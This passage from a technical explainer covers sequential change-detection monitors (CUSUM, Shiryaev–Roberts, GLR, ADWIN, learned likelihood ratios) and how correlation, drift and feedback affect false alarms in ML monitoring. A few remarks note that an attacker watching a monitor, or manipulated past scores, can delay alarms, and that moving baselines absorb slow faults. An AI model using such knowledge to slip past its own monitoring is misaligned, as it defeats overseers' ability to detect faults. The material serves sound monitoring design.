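CUSUM is in effect a moving average whose window length depends on the data, because the sum S covers only the scores since the last reset. If that window contains w scores, S reaches h when their average reaches k + h/w. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this limit is 5.5 for one score, 1.5 for five, 1.0 for ten and 0.7 for twenty-five. CUSUM therefore behaves like a set of moving averages of every length, each with its own limit, and alarms as soon as one of them reaches its limit.

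The resets also remove most of the inertia that slows an EWMA. S is never below zero when the change occurs, however low the past scores were, so a single score of 5.5 always triggers an alarm. The EWMA with λ = 0.05 needed a score of 9.6 when its average was zero.

### The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

CUSUM uses only the change-point with the largest likelihood ratio, so if a change at step 5 explains the scores best, a change at step 3 that explains them almost as well adds nothing to S. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic instead adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change-points.

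It too has a simple recursion. A new score multiplies the likelihood ratio of every earlier change-point by Λ, and it adds one new candidate whose likelihood ratio is just Λ. The total therefore goes from R to RΛ + Λ, or

new R = (1 + R)Λ,

starting from R = 0. The rule alarms when R reaches a threshold A.

At step 10 of the example, R is 512. The candidate change at step 5 contributes 164 of this, which is e^5.1, the exponential of the CUSUM. The candidate at step 3 contributes 110, and the other eight contribute the rest. R is on a multiplicative scale, so most people plot its logarithm.

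The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic grew out of Shiryaev's work on change-points with a known distribution. Suppose that if the change has not yet happened, it happens at the next step with probability ρ. The best rule is then to alarm when the probability that the change has happened, given the scores, is high enough. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that this is the same as alarming when a statistic R, updated at each step to (1 + R)Λ/(1 − ρ), crosses a threshold. As ρ approaches zero, meaning that the change is expected only in the very distant future, this recursion becomes that of Shiryaev–Roberts.

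### Why the threshold limits false alarms

R has a property that makes its threshold unusually easy to choose. Under the baseline, the mean of Λ is exactly 1. Λ is the density after the change divided by the baseline density. Taking the mean multiplies each value of Λ by the baseline density, which cancels the denominator and leaves the density after the change. That density adds up to 1 over all possible scores.

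The expected value of the next R, given all the scores so far, is therefore 1 + R. R grows by one per step on average even when nothing is wrong, so R minus the number of steps is a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given everything observed so far, equals its current value.

R can be thought of as the total money held by a group of gamblers. At each step, a new gambler arrives with one coin, and every gambler present bets all their money on the next score at odds that multiply it by Λ. Under the baseline these bets are fair, so on average R equals the number of coins brought in, which is the number of steps.

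This is still true at the moment of an alarm. The result that says so, Doob's optional stopping theorem, has some technical conditions, and Veeravalli and Banerjee report that they hold here. So if T is the step of a false alarm, the mean of T equals the mean of R at step T. But R must be at least A for the rule to alarm. The ARL is therefore at least A, and a threshold of 10,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000, with no simulation and whatever the shape of the two distributions, provided that the designer knows them. (E-processes extend this kind of argument to baselines that are only partly known.)

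The guarantee is somewhat conservative because R is usually above A, not equal to it, when the alarm is raised. For a shift of 1, R at the alarm averages about 1.8 times A, so an ARL of 930 needs an A of only about 520.

The same argument gives a lower bound on CUSUM's ARL. While the CUSUM is above zero, its exponential (in log-likelihood units) is the largest of the likelihood ratios that make up R, so it can't exceed their sum. A CUSUM with threshold log A therefore never alarms before a Shiryaev–Roberts rule with threshold A, and its ARL is also at least A. The bound is much looser for CUSUM than for Shiryaev–Roberts. With δ = 1 and h = 5, it guarantees an ARL of e^5, or 148, while standard quality-control tables give 930. An operator who wanted an ARL of 930 and relied on the bound would set h at 6.8. The real ARL would then be nearly 6,000, and the mean delay for a shift of 1 would be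 about 14 steps instead of 10.4. For this reason, most designers calculate the CUSUM limit numerically.

### What each rule is best at

Several theorems show that these rules are the best possible, but the quantity minimised differs between theorems. All the theorems require the ARL to be at least a given value, and assume that the scores are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known.

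In 1971, Lorden proved the first result, that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal for his worst-past measure of delay. As the required ARL grows without limit, the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the shortest possible delay tends to 1. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes his proof. Lorden treated CUSUM as a family of tests, one starting at each step and looking for a change at that step. If each test has a probability of at most α of ever giving a false alarm, the first false alarm from any of them takes at least 1/α steps on average. After a change, the first alarm comes no later than the alarm from the test that started at the change-point, so the established theory of single tests gives the delay.

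George Moustakides strengthened this result in 1986 by proving that CUSUM minimises Lorden's measure exactly, not only in the limit, at every ARL it can be set to meet. A statistician had devised the rule by intuition some thirty years earlier.

The worst-case delay for CUSUM is also easy to compute. Its sum starts at zero and never falls below it, so the least favourable past is one that leaves the sum at zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee use this to show that Lorden's and Pollak's measures agree for CUSUM, and that both equal the delay from a fresh start. The same holds for Shiryaev–Roberts when R starts at zero. Fresh-start delays make heavy smoothing look faster than it is, but for these two rules they equal the worst-case delay. A one-sided EWMA has infinite delay under Lorden's measure when scores are normally distributed, because past scores can have pushed the average arbitrarily low.

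Pollak's criterion, which averages the delay over possible pasts instead of taking the worst past, has proved harder to work with. In 1985 Pollak studied a version of Shiryaev–Roberts that starts R at a random value, drawn from the distribution R settles into after a long run without an alarm. He showed that the gap between its delay and the shortest possible delay shrinks to zero as the ARL grows. Later work found that a suitably chosen fixed starting value also achieves this, and that the delay of the plain rule, which starts from zero, stays within a constant number of steps of the shortest possible. CUSUM is also asymptotically optimal under Pollak's criterion, but only in the weaker sense that the ratio of its delay to the shortest possible delay tends to 1.

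*On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Pollak and Tartakovsky, 2007) may contain the most relevant result for a monitor that runs for years. Pollak and Tartakovsky consider an operator who restarts the rule after every false alarm, and a change that comes only after many restarts. Shiryaev–Roberts then exactly minimises the mean delay, whatever the ARL. They first prove that the rule minimises the sum of the expected delays over all possible change-points, where an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. They then use a known fact about repeated cycles, that after many restarts the chance that the current run began a given number of steps ago is proportional to the chance that a run lasts that long. Dividing the sum by the ARL therefore gives the mean delay for a distant change.

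Choosing between the rules thus depends partly on which measure suits the problem. In *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, Moustakides (2008) argues that Lorden's and Pollak's measures differ in what they assume about the timing of the change, which the usual complaint that Lorden's is too pessimistic overlooks. If whether the change occurs at each step can depend on the scores so far, the worst case is Lorden's measure; if the timing is unrelated to the scores, it is Pollak's. Moustakides thinks the first model is often more realistic, because the events that trigger a change may leave some trace in the data beforehand. He also warns that simulations usually place the change at an arbitrary step, which favours rules designed for the second model.

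This argument also applies to an overloaded system that gives odd scores before it fails, not just to an attacker who watches the monitor. It matters less for a routine software update, whose date is unrelated to earlier scores. The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rarely makes a large difference in practice, because both have the same delay to a first approximation once the ARL is large.

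### Short run lengths

A preprint dated 22 September 2026, *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026), offers the first general solution to Pollak's problem at a fixed, finite ARL. Tajer describes each rule by the probability that it has not yet alarmed, given the scores so far. The ARL and the delays then become simple sums of these probabilities. He sets a limit on the delay, finds the largest ARL that any rule can achieve within that limit, and searches for the smallest limit at which this ARL is large enough.

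The resulting rules resemble Shiryaev–Roberts, but the amount Tajer's recursion adds for each new change-point and the alarm threshold can both vary from step to step. Shiryaev–Roberts is the special case in which both are constant.

One example shows that the extra freedom can matter. The scores are flags, either 0 or 1. A flag is 1 with probability 1/4 before the change and 1/2 after it. For a required ARL γ between 1 and 4, the shortest possible delay under Pollak's measure is

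3γ/(γ + 2),

where an alarm on the first changed score counts as one step. No Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a constant threshold can do better than 2, whatever its starting value and even if that value is random.

For example, the formula gives 1.5 when γ = 2. The best rule always alarms on a 1 and alarms on a 0 with probability 1/3. It therefore alarms on half of all steps under the baseline, for an ARL of 2, and on two-thirds of steps after the change, for a mean delay of 1.5. A constant threshold on R can't do this, because once R's starting value is set, the scores alone determine whether the rule alarms. The advantage disappears at γ = 4.

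An ARL of 4 is useless to an operator. Tajer also examines normal scores at an ARL of 10, where his calculated rule beats the best Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a fixed starting value by at most about 2%, and by almost nothing for large shifts. He presents these figures as numerical approximations without certified error bounds. The preprint settles a long-standing theoretical question if its proofs are correct, but it gives no reason to replace either standard rule in a monitor with an ARL in the thousands.

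### The logarithmic limit

Both rules gather evidence in the form of log-likelihood ratios. After the change, the average gain per step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For normal scores it is δ²/2, since log Λ is δx − δ²/2 and x has a mean of δ. If an ARL of γ requires about log γ of evidence, then the delay should be about

log γ / (Kullback–Leibler divergence),

with the natural logarithm. At an ARL of 10,000, the logarithm is 9.2. This gives 74 steps for δ = 0.5, 18 for δ = 1 and 5 for δ = 2.

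No rule can beat this formula by a fixed percentage once the ARL is large enough. Tze Leung Lai proved this in a general form, and a numerical example shows how the argument works. If a rule has an ARL of 10,000 and the shift is 1, then at some step the chance of a false alarm within the next five steps, given none so far, must be at most 5/10,000. If the chance were higher at every step, false alarms would come too often for an ARL of 10,000.

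Now suppose the change happens at that step. If the log-likelihood ratio of a sequence of scores is at most 5, the sequence is at most e^5, or 148, times as probable after the change as before. Such sequences therefore produce an alarm within five steps with a probability of at most 148 × 5/10,000, or 7.4%. Any other alarm must come from a sequence with a log ratio above 5. Five changed scores give a log ratio with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.2, and it passes 5 at some point in only about 15% of cases. Adding the two probabilities shows that no rule has more than about a 22% chance of detecting this change within five steps.

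By this formula, halving the shift makes detection about four times slower, because the divergence depends on δ². Making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed number of steps to the delay. For δ = 1, that number is log 10 divided by 0.5, or 4.6 steps. Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations of Shiryaev's rule show the same pattern, with δ = 1, ρ = 0.01 and the probability of a false alarm in place of the ARL. Reducing that probability from 0.0056 to 0.00056 raised the mean delay from 13.9 to 18.6 steps, and a further reduction by a factor of 100 raised it to 27.6. By contrast, raising a plain threshold's ARL from 741 to about 19,500 in the first section added more than 450 steps to its delay for the same shift.

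The formula is only a first approximation, however, and people sometimes misread it as a strict minimum. Standard tables for a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 show the difference:

| Shift size δ | Mean run length, CUSUM | log(930) / (δ²/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 930 | – |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 55 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

At δ = 1, the shift for which k = 0.5 is the right choice, CUSUM takes 10.4 steps where the formula gives 13.7. The theorem still holds because it concerns only the ratio of the two as the ARL grows, and a constant difference of three steps eventually becomes negligible. The difference arises because an ARL of 930 requires a threshold of only 5, rather than log 930 ≈ 6.8. The threshold is lower partly because each run of scores that looks like a change but isn't one lasts several steps.

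An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund includes this constant. Let Δ be δ − k, the average change in S per step, and let b be h + 1.166, where the extra 1.166 allows for S jumping past its limits. The mean run length from a fresh start is then roughly

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²).

With k = 0.5 and h = 5 it gives 938 for no change and 10.3 for a shift of 1, very close to the tables. When δ = k the formula reduces to b², which is 38.0 for a shift of 0.5 and matches exactly. For a CUSUM with the correct k and a large ARL, it simplifies to

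delay ≈ (log ARL + log(δ²/2) − 1) / (δ²/2).

At an ARL of 10,000, this gives delays of 49, 15 and 4.5 steps for shifts of 0.5, 1 and 2. The first-order formula gives 74 steps for a shift of 0.5, which is about 50% too high, but it nearly agrees with this result for a shift of 2. Because CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's measure, these delays are also close to the shortest worst-case delays any rule can achieve at that ARL.

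### EWMA compared with CUSUM

Tajer lists a 1993 paper by Srivastava and Wu as an early comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. The long-run part of such a comparison follows from the mean-response formula in the previous section.

For a large ARL, the limit L must satisfy L² ≈ 2 log ARL, because the chance that a normal variable exceeds L shrinks like e^(−L²/2). Let u be the height of the EWMA's limit as a fraction of the shift. For small λ, u is L√(λ/2)/δ, and the mean of the average reaches the limit after −ln(1 − u)/λ steps. Substituting for λ gives a delay of

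(log ARL/δ²) × (−ln(1 − u)/u²).

The best choice of λ makes u about 0.72, which makes the second factor 2.46. The corresponding factor for CUSUM is 2, so even with λ tuned to the shift, an EWMA eventually takes about 23% longer than CUSUM. It takes longer because the EWMA's mean approaches the new level ever more slowly, while the CUSUM keeps rising at a constant rate.

A plain moving average does better than an EWMA by this measure. Its shortest usable window, (L/δ)², equals the first-order limit, 2 log ARL/δ². If the designer knows the shift and sets the window accordingly, a moving average matches CUSUM to first order as the ARL grows. CUSUM's advantage is that its window adjusts when the shift is larger than expected.

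EWMA and CUSUM differ little at commonly used run lengths. Lucas and Saccucci's two-sided EWMA with λ = 0.1 has an ARL of 500, and a pair of CUSUMs with k = 0.5 and h = 5, one for each direction, has an ARL of about 465. For a shift of 1, the EWMA takes 10.3 steps to alarm from a fresh start and the CUSUMs take 10.4. The EWMA is faster for a shift of 0.5, taking 31.3 steps compared with 38.0. It is slower for a shift of 3, taking 2.87 steps compared with 2.57.

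The comparison behind this near tie slightly favors the EWMA, because a fresh start is the worst case for CUSUM but not for an EWMA. Even so, an operator who already has a well-tuned EWMA would gain little speed on average by replacing it. The better reason to switch is protection against past scores that, by chance or manipulation, would delay the alarm. An advantage of the EWMA is that its value estimates the current mean score, which is easier to interpret on a dashboard than a CUSUM value.

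### Setting k for the wrong shift

CUSUM's optimality depends on k being half the true shift, and operators seldom know the shift in advance. The cost of a wrong guess follows from how fast S rises. After a change it gains δ − k per step. For a large ARL, the limit h has to be about log ARL/(2k), so the delay is about

log ARL / (2k(δ − k)).

This is smallest at k = δ/2. With k = 0.5, a shift of 2 takes a third longer to detect than with the ideal k, and a shift of 3 takes 80% longer. These delays are short, so this adds only a step or two. A shift smaller than expected is a much bigger problem. As δ falls towards k, S rises more and more slowly, and if δ is below k, S tends to fall even after the change. An alarm then depends on a chance run of high scores, much as a false alarm does.

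The next table uses Siegmund's approximation for three CUSUMs, each with an ARL of 10,000.

| Designed for a shift of | k | h | Delay, δ = 0.25 | Delay, δ = 0.5 | Delay, δ = 1 | Delay, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 13.1 | 204 | 49 | 18 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.35 | 524 | 73 | 15 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.79 | 1,490 | 271 | 25 | 4.5 |

The CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 takes three or four steps longer than the ideal rule when the shift is larger. The one designed for a shift of 2 takes more than five times as long as the ideal rule when the shift is 0.5. An operator who is unsure how large the shift will be is therefore safer choosing k for the smallest shift worth an alarm. Other rules estimate the size of the shift from the scores themselves, which takes more computation and adds some delay.

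A small k also makes a CUSUM more sensitive to errors in its baseline. The first CUSUM is the fastest to detect a real fault that shifts the scores by δ = 0.25, but a healthy system's scores may also lie a quarter of a standard deviation above the estimated baseline, because the healthy sample was small or the traffic has changed harmlessly. The figures in the δ = 0.25 column are then times to a false alarm, and the ARL falls from 10,000 steps to about 200 for the first CUSUM and about 1,500 for the third. A rule that accumulates evidence over a long period also accumulates any error in its baseline, so k should be larger than the baseline errors the operator expects.

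## What if the size of the change is unknown or the scores are correlated?

Monitors of machine learning systems rarely have the known distributions and independent scores that the optimality results for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts assume.

### Estimating the shift

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates the size of the shift from the scores, separately for each candidate change-point. In the running example, if the n scores since a candidate change-point add up to s, their log-likelihood ratio for a shift of size δ is δs − nδ²/2. This reaches its maximum, s²/(2n), when δ equals the average score, s/n. A test for upward shifts takes the largest of these maxima among candidates with a positive s, and alarms when it reaches a limit b.

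For the ten invented scores in the previous section, the best candidate for the change point, as of step 10, is again step 5. The six scores from step 5 to step 10 add up to 8.1, so the estimated shift is their mean, 1.35, and the GLR statistic is 5.5. CUSUM, with an assumed shift of 1, reached 5.1. The GLR statistic can't be lower than CUSUM's because it uses the shift that gives the highest value for the observed scores. It therefore needs a higher limit for the same ARL.

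The condition s²/(2n) ≥ b holds exactly when the average of the last n scores is at least √(2b)/√n. The GLR test therefore runs moving averages of every length at once, all with the same L = √(2b).

This flexibility requires more computation. CUSUM can store only the leading candidate change-point, but here each candidate has its own estimated shift, so the monitor must in general recompute all of them, and their number grows at every step. In 1998 Lai limited the search to change-points in a recent window. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Score-based Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Models*, credit him with proving that this version is asymptotically optimal under Pollak's criterion even when the scores are not independent.

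For independent normal scores, the window raises the required threshold only slightly. A standard normal variable exceeds L with probability at most e^(−L²/2)/2, which here is e^(−b)/2. With w candidates, the chance of a false alarm at any one step is at most w times that. Setting b to log(w × ARL) makes this bound 1/(2 × ARL), and the bound for dependent steps in the first section then guarantees the required ARL. This b exceeds the value for a known shift by log w, which becomes negligible next to log ARL if the window grows slowly enough.

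At an ARL of 10,000 and w = 120, b is 14. The mean response reaches b after 2b/δ² steps, which is 112, 28 and 7 steps for shifts of 0.5, 1 and 2. The first-order limit on the delay for a known shift is 74, 18 and 5 steps. Simulation would give a lower b, because sums over neighbouring windows share most of their scores. The window must hold at least 2b/δ² scores, so detecting a shift of 0.25 would take a window of about 500.

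A CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 took 49, 18 and 8 steps to detect the same three shifts, and it is much simpler. The GLR test therefore has little advantage for a single stream of scores with a moderate range of possible shifts. It is more useful when shifts may range from faint to very large, or when several features of the scores can change at once.

### Comparing recent scores with older ones

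ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't need a known baseline either. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007 for scores between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's errors. It keeps a window of n recent scores and considers ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ scores and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than

√(½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/α)),

When ADWIN detects a change, it raises an alarm and drops the oldest scores from its window. Otherwise the window keeps growing. To save memory, ADWIN stores the scores as totals over blocks, with longer blocks for older scores, and tests for a change only at the block edges.

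If the mean is constant throughout the window, the chance of a false signal at any step is at most α. With α = 0.002, this guarantees an ARL of only about 250 steps, but the actual ARL is usually much longer because the formula allows for the most variable scores possible.

The same conservatism makes ADWIN slow. Suppose a classifier's error rate has been 10% for 1,000 steps. The formula requires about 90 new scores to detect a jump to 40%, and about 4,200 to detect a rise to 20%. For the smaller change, a CUSUM given both rates would need roughly 200 at an ARL of 10,000. Bifet and Gavaldà also gave a version that uses the observed variance and is faster when errors are rare. With either version, the new level becomes the baseline once ADWIN drops the old scores, so an operator who misses the first signal may not get another.

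### Learning the likelihood ratio

The GLR test still assumes that the scores follow a known family of distributions, such as the normal. A designer who has examples from before and after the change can avoid that assumption by training a classifier on equal numbers of both. The classifier outputs the probability p that an example came from after the change. If the classifier is accurate, p/(1 − p) is the likelihood ratio Λ, and its logarithm can be used directly in the CUSUM recursion.

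*DeepLLR-CUSUM* (Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small neural network. On hourly network-traffic data and on synthetic changes in the shape or dependence of the data, its mean delay was 1.2 to 1.3 samples. The delay was 1.3 to 1.5 samples for a CUSUM that assumed normal data, and 28 to 55 for one that used the forecast errors of a recurrent network. The small advantage over the normal CUSUM is weak evidence, because a delay of 1.3 samples leaves almost no room for improvement. The much longer delay with forecast errors shows that relying on them can discard most of the evidence for a change.

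When a model gives the density only up to an unknown constant, as many generative models do, Wu and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with the Hyvärinen score. For a density q of a single variable, this is half the squared slope of log q plus the second derivative of log q. Multiplying q by a constant doesn't change the slope of log q, so there is no need to calculate the constant. The CUSUM increment is the score under the baseline minus the score under the changed distribution, times a factor λ (unrelated to the EWMA's λ).

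In the running example, the Hyvärinen score is x²/2 − 1 under the baseline and (x − δ)²/2 − 1 after the change. Subtracting the second from the first gives δx − δ²/2, which is the log-likelihood ratio, so with λ = 1 the rule is ordinary CUSUM. Wu and colleagues prove asymptotic optimality for normal distributions that differ only in their means and have independent components of equal variance. For other distributions, they choose λ so that the exponential of the increment has a baseline mean of at most 1. The betting argument for Shiryaev–Roberts then applies, and a threshold of τ guarantees an ARL of at least e^τ.

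The delay is about log(ARL) / (λD), where D is the Fisher divergence, half the mean squared difference between the two slopes. (The paper's definition omits the half, but its other formulas require it.) In synthetic tests, the rule performed about as well as CUSUM and beat two kernel-based detectors on all the non-normal data.

This still requires a formula for both densities. In *Sequential Change Point Detection via Denoising Score Matching*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) train neural networks to estimate the slopes from data. The estimates are poor where examples are scarce, so they add random noise to the training data. More noise improves the estimates there but distorts the distribution, so a moderate amount works best. In two synthetic tests with 1,000 reference points, their method came closer than the other learned rules to the delays of rules with full knowledge.

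Zhou and colleagues also describe an online version that needs no examples from after the change. It starts with a copy of the baseline network and keeps retraining it on the last w observations. This adds roughly w steps to their upper bound on the delay, plus terms that matter less as the threshold rises. The only real test used one set of signals from three stations before a 2014 earthquake in China. With a window of 10 hourly readings, the statistic stayed low for months and rose in mid-June, near the time experts had identified as the start of a precursor. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found a reliable earthquake precursor, so this is weak evidence of real detection.

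### Testing the errors of a model trained on normal data

In most deployments there are no examples of the fault. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, train a forecasting or reconstruction model on normal data alone and monitor its squared error. They clip each error at a limit C, usually the 95th percentile of healthy errors, so that one extreme value can't trigger an alarm. If e is the clipped error, and μ and σ² are its baseline mean and variance, the CUSUM adds

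(e − μ)² − σ² − c

at each step. Without the constant c, this has a mean of zero under the baseline. After a change, its mean is the increase in variance plus the squared shift in the mean, so the rule responds to both. It may miss a change that makes the errors smaller and steadier. An agent stuck repeating one action could have this effect, because its next step is easy to forecast.

A threshold of 2C⁴ log(ARL)/c provably guarantees the target average run length (ARL). In the main test, a simulated target left a steady helical climb at step 50 and began an accelerating spiral. With a target ARL of 5,000, the rule took 20.5 steps on average to detect the change, with no misses and no early alarms. A nearest-neighbour method missed between 13% and 87% of the changes. A kernel method applied to the same model's errors took 20.6 and 20.8 steps at its best block sizes, but finding those sizes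 requires data from after the change.

This delay is shorter than the theorem's threshold allows. With squared errors clipped at C and c = 0.4C, as stated, the sum would take at least 68 steps to reach that threshold. The experiment presumably used a lower threshold, in which case the ARL guarantee doesn't apply.

Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos also test whether a whole stream is normal or abnormal by comparing a running average of the same quantity with limits that tighten as scores arrive. On network data, this test identified denial-of-service attacks after 6 steps with a miss rate of 0.4%. Averaging the errors over a fixed window needed at least 20 steps to be as accurate.

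Their main theorems assume that the errors are independent, on the grounds that a good model has already learned whatever is predictable. A weaker version covers errors whose mean can't be predicted from the past. If the model leaves some of the pattern unlearned, the errors are correlated and neither version applies.

### How correlation causes false alarms

Let neighbouring healthy scores have a correlation of φ, scores two steps apart φ², and so on. High scores then tend to come in runs. A plain threshold has the same chance of a false alarm at each step as before, but averages and sums vary more, because neighbouring deviations no longer cancel as often. Over a long stretch, the variance of a sum is larger than for independent scores by a factor of

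V = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

For φ = 0.5, V is 3. A moving average of 25 scores then has a standard deviation of 0.34 instead of 0.2. The usual limit for L = 3 is 0.6, which is only 1.8 of these standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of exceeding it at a given step rises from 0.13% to 3.8%.

Correlated scores also make CUSUM raise false alarms more often. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, Siegmund's approximation, rescaled for the larger variance, gives an ARL of roughly 150 for φ = 0.25 and roughly 40 for φ = 0.5, down from 938 for independent scores. The rescaling is crude for such short runs, but the drop is clearly large. Restoring the original ARL at φ = 0.5 requires raising h to about 13, which increases the delay in detecting a shift of 1 from 10 steps to about 25.

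One remedy is to forecast each score from the previous one and monitor the forecast errors, which are independent. This corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't restore the detection speed. The forecast errors have variance 1 − φ², and after the first changed score their mean is only (1 − φ)δ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence per step is therefore δ²/(2V). To first order, the shortest possible delay is V times longer, because each score contains less information about a lasting shift when the healthy noise is correlated.

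### Overlapping windows and smoothing before CUSUM

A monitor can also create correlation by computing scores from overlapping windows. Nie and Yue (2026), in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*, slide a window along a data stream, compute one score from the geometry of the data in each window, and feed these scores to CUSUM. If the window covers w observations and moves forward r observations at a time, two scores share observations exactly when they are fewer than g steps apart, where g is w/r rounded up. If the raw data are independent, the scores are therefore (g − 1)-dependent, meaning that scores at least g steps apart are independent.

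Their sufficient condition for limiting false alarms over a fixed period makes the CUSUM limit proportional to g. The bound on the expected delay includes one term proportional to that limit and another proportional to g, so nearly the whole bound grows with g. If windows of 50 observations move one observation at a time, g is 50. If they move 50 at a time, g is 1, but each step takes 50 times as long. The bound is about the same in raw observations either way, so it doesn't show that overlapping the windows shortens the delay. But it is only an upper bound, and more frequent updates may still help in practice.

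Nie and Yue use a moving-block bootstrap to set limits for dependent scores. They draw blocks of consecutive healthy scores at random and join them into long artificial streams, which preserves most of the correlation. They run CUSUM on each stream, record its highest value, and choose the lowest limit that keeps the share of streams reaching it within the permitted level. *DeepLLR-CUSUM* also sets its limits with a block bootstrap.

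Smoothing scores before passing them to CUSUM creates the same kind of overlap. Suppose an operator replaces independent scores with their 10-step moving average, rescales the average to variance 1, and uses the textbook k = 0.5 and h = 5. An average that is 1.5 standard deviations too high by chance stays high for several steps and adds about 1 to the sum at each step, so false alarms will be frequent. The variance factor V is w for a moving average. For an EWMA, it is (2 − λ)/λ, the equivalent window from the section on smoothing.

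A correct limit removes the extra false alarms, but smoothing still doesn't help. CUSUM already averages out noise, so smoothing its input mostly adds delay. Each raw score enters w successive averages with weight 1/w, so the running total of the averages is almost a delayed copy of the running total of the raw scores. Once the window has filled with changed scores, the lag is (w − 1)/2 steps, or 4.5 steps for w = 10. Clipping can limit the effect of isolated extreme scores without this lag.

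### Estimated and moving baselines

Correlation also makes it harder to estimate the limits. Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, monitor whether the relation between a model's inputs and the correct outputs has changed. Their scores, the slopes of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, average zero over the training data. They smooth these scores with an EWMA and measure how far the smoothed scores lie from their baseline mean.

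An earlier method by Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to one half of the training data and set the limit using the smoothed scores of the other half. With 2,000 training points and a target of one false alarm per 1,000 steps, it raised false alarms at more than 6% of steps. The smoothing (λ = 0.01) was equivalent to a window of 199 scores, so the second half contained only about five independent averages, too few to estimate a limit that should be exceeded only once in 1,000 steps. According to Wu and Apley, the method needs at least 10,000 points in the second half for this target.

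Their replacement uses all the data for fitting and has two nested loops. The outer loop draws a random sample of the training data with replacement and refits the model, to capture the uncertainty in the fit. Each sample leaves out 36.8% of the points on average. The inner loop draws artificial future streams from the left-out points and runs the EWMA on each stream. The limit at each step is the value that the chosen share of streams exceeds.

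The small number of left-out points adds variance that the method has to remove. With 2,000 points and λ = 0.01, the paper's formula puts the uncorrected variance about 25% too high in the long run, which would make the limits too wide. With the correction, the false-alarm rate in this example stayed close to the 0.1% target. In a second example, a neural network with 3,000 training points, the corrected method's rate stayed near or below 0.1%, while the older method's rate was nearly 100 times the target at low noise.

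These results concern the chance of an alarm at each step, not the average run length (ARL), which Wu and Apley found took too much computation to simulate. When the scores are dependent, a 0.1% chance of an alarm at each step guarantees an ARL of only about 500 steps. The results also assume that observations are independent and that the baseline does not change.

If healthy behaviour drifts, operators often subtract a slowly updated average from each score, but this moving baseline also adapts to real faults. Suppose a CUSUM with k = 0.5 measures scores against an EWMA baseline. After a shift of 1, the baseline moves toward the new level, and the sum stops rising once the remaining gap falls below 0.5. The expected rise peaks at about 3 for λ = 0.05, which is below a limit of 5, and at about 15 for λ = 0.01.

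Slow drift is even harder to detect. If the mean rises by 0.001 standard deviations per step, a moving baseline with λ = 0.01 stays only 0.1 standard deviations behind. With the limit set for an ARL of 10,000, Siegmund's approximation gives a mean wait of about 2,800 steps, by which time the mean has moved by 2.8 standard deviations. Against a fixed baseline, the expected sum would reach the limit by about step 620. Adding a second, fixed baseline takes little extra computation and helps catch slow drift, although harmless drift will eventually cause alarms against it too.

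### When predictions change the outcomes

A monitor can also go wrong because people act on the model's predictions. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses an early-warning system for sepsis that predicts which patients will go into septic shock under standard care. Doctors give antibiotics sooner to patients it flags, and some of those patients avoid shock as a result, which makes the predictions for them look wrong.

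Monitoring only untreated patients avoids outcomes altered by the extra treatment, but this group changes as doctors learn to trust the system. Suppose half of all patients have a 10% risk, the other half have a 50% risk, and the model predicts both correctly. If nobody receives extra treatment, 30% of the monitored patients have the bad outcome. If doctors later treat four-fifths of the high-risk patients, the rate among the untreated falls to 17%. A monitor of this rate would raise a false alarm, although neither the model nor the patient population has changed.

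Feng and colleagues instead monitor outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. In the example, untreated patients with a predicted risk of 50% still have the bad outcome half the time, however many others receive treatment. This method works if treatment depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts that the monitor accounts for. It also works if doctors use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias at each predicted risk stays constant over time. That bias could change if doctors come to trust the model more and rely less on their own judgement. The monitoring must also exclude data used to update the model, because they would make later predictions depend on earlier outcomes.

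Neither condition ensures quick detection. If doctors trust a model enough to treat almost every high-risk patient, few untreated ones remain to show that its high-risk predictions have become wrong, which can delay detection. When applied to predictions of postoperative nausea and vomiting, the monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a risk calculator that was not updated, while a continually retrained version remained well calibrated.

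The same feedback arises in any system that blocks or escalates requests with high anomaly scores, because the operator never sees what the blocked requests would have done. Letting a small random share of low-stakes cases through would give the operator outcomes that the model's decisions haven't affected.

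## Can false alarms be limited without knowing how the scores are distributed?

The thresholds for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts guarantee an average run length (ARL) only if the baseline distribution is known, which it isn't for most anomaly scores. An operator can still limit false alarms by counting them on healthy runs to set the threshold, or by using a statistic whose false-alarm bound holds for many baselines at once.

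### Calibrating a threshold on healthy runs

For tasks with a clear beginning and end, Dubey's threshold allows a chosen share of healthy runs to raise an alarm. But the false alarm rate measured on a small sample can be lower than the true rate by chance. If one of 20 healthy runs exceeds the threshold, the measured rate is 5%, yet a monitor with a true rate of 10% would raise at most one alarm in 20 such runs 39% of the time.

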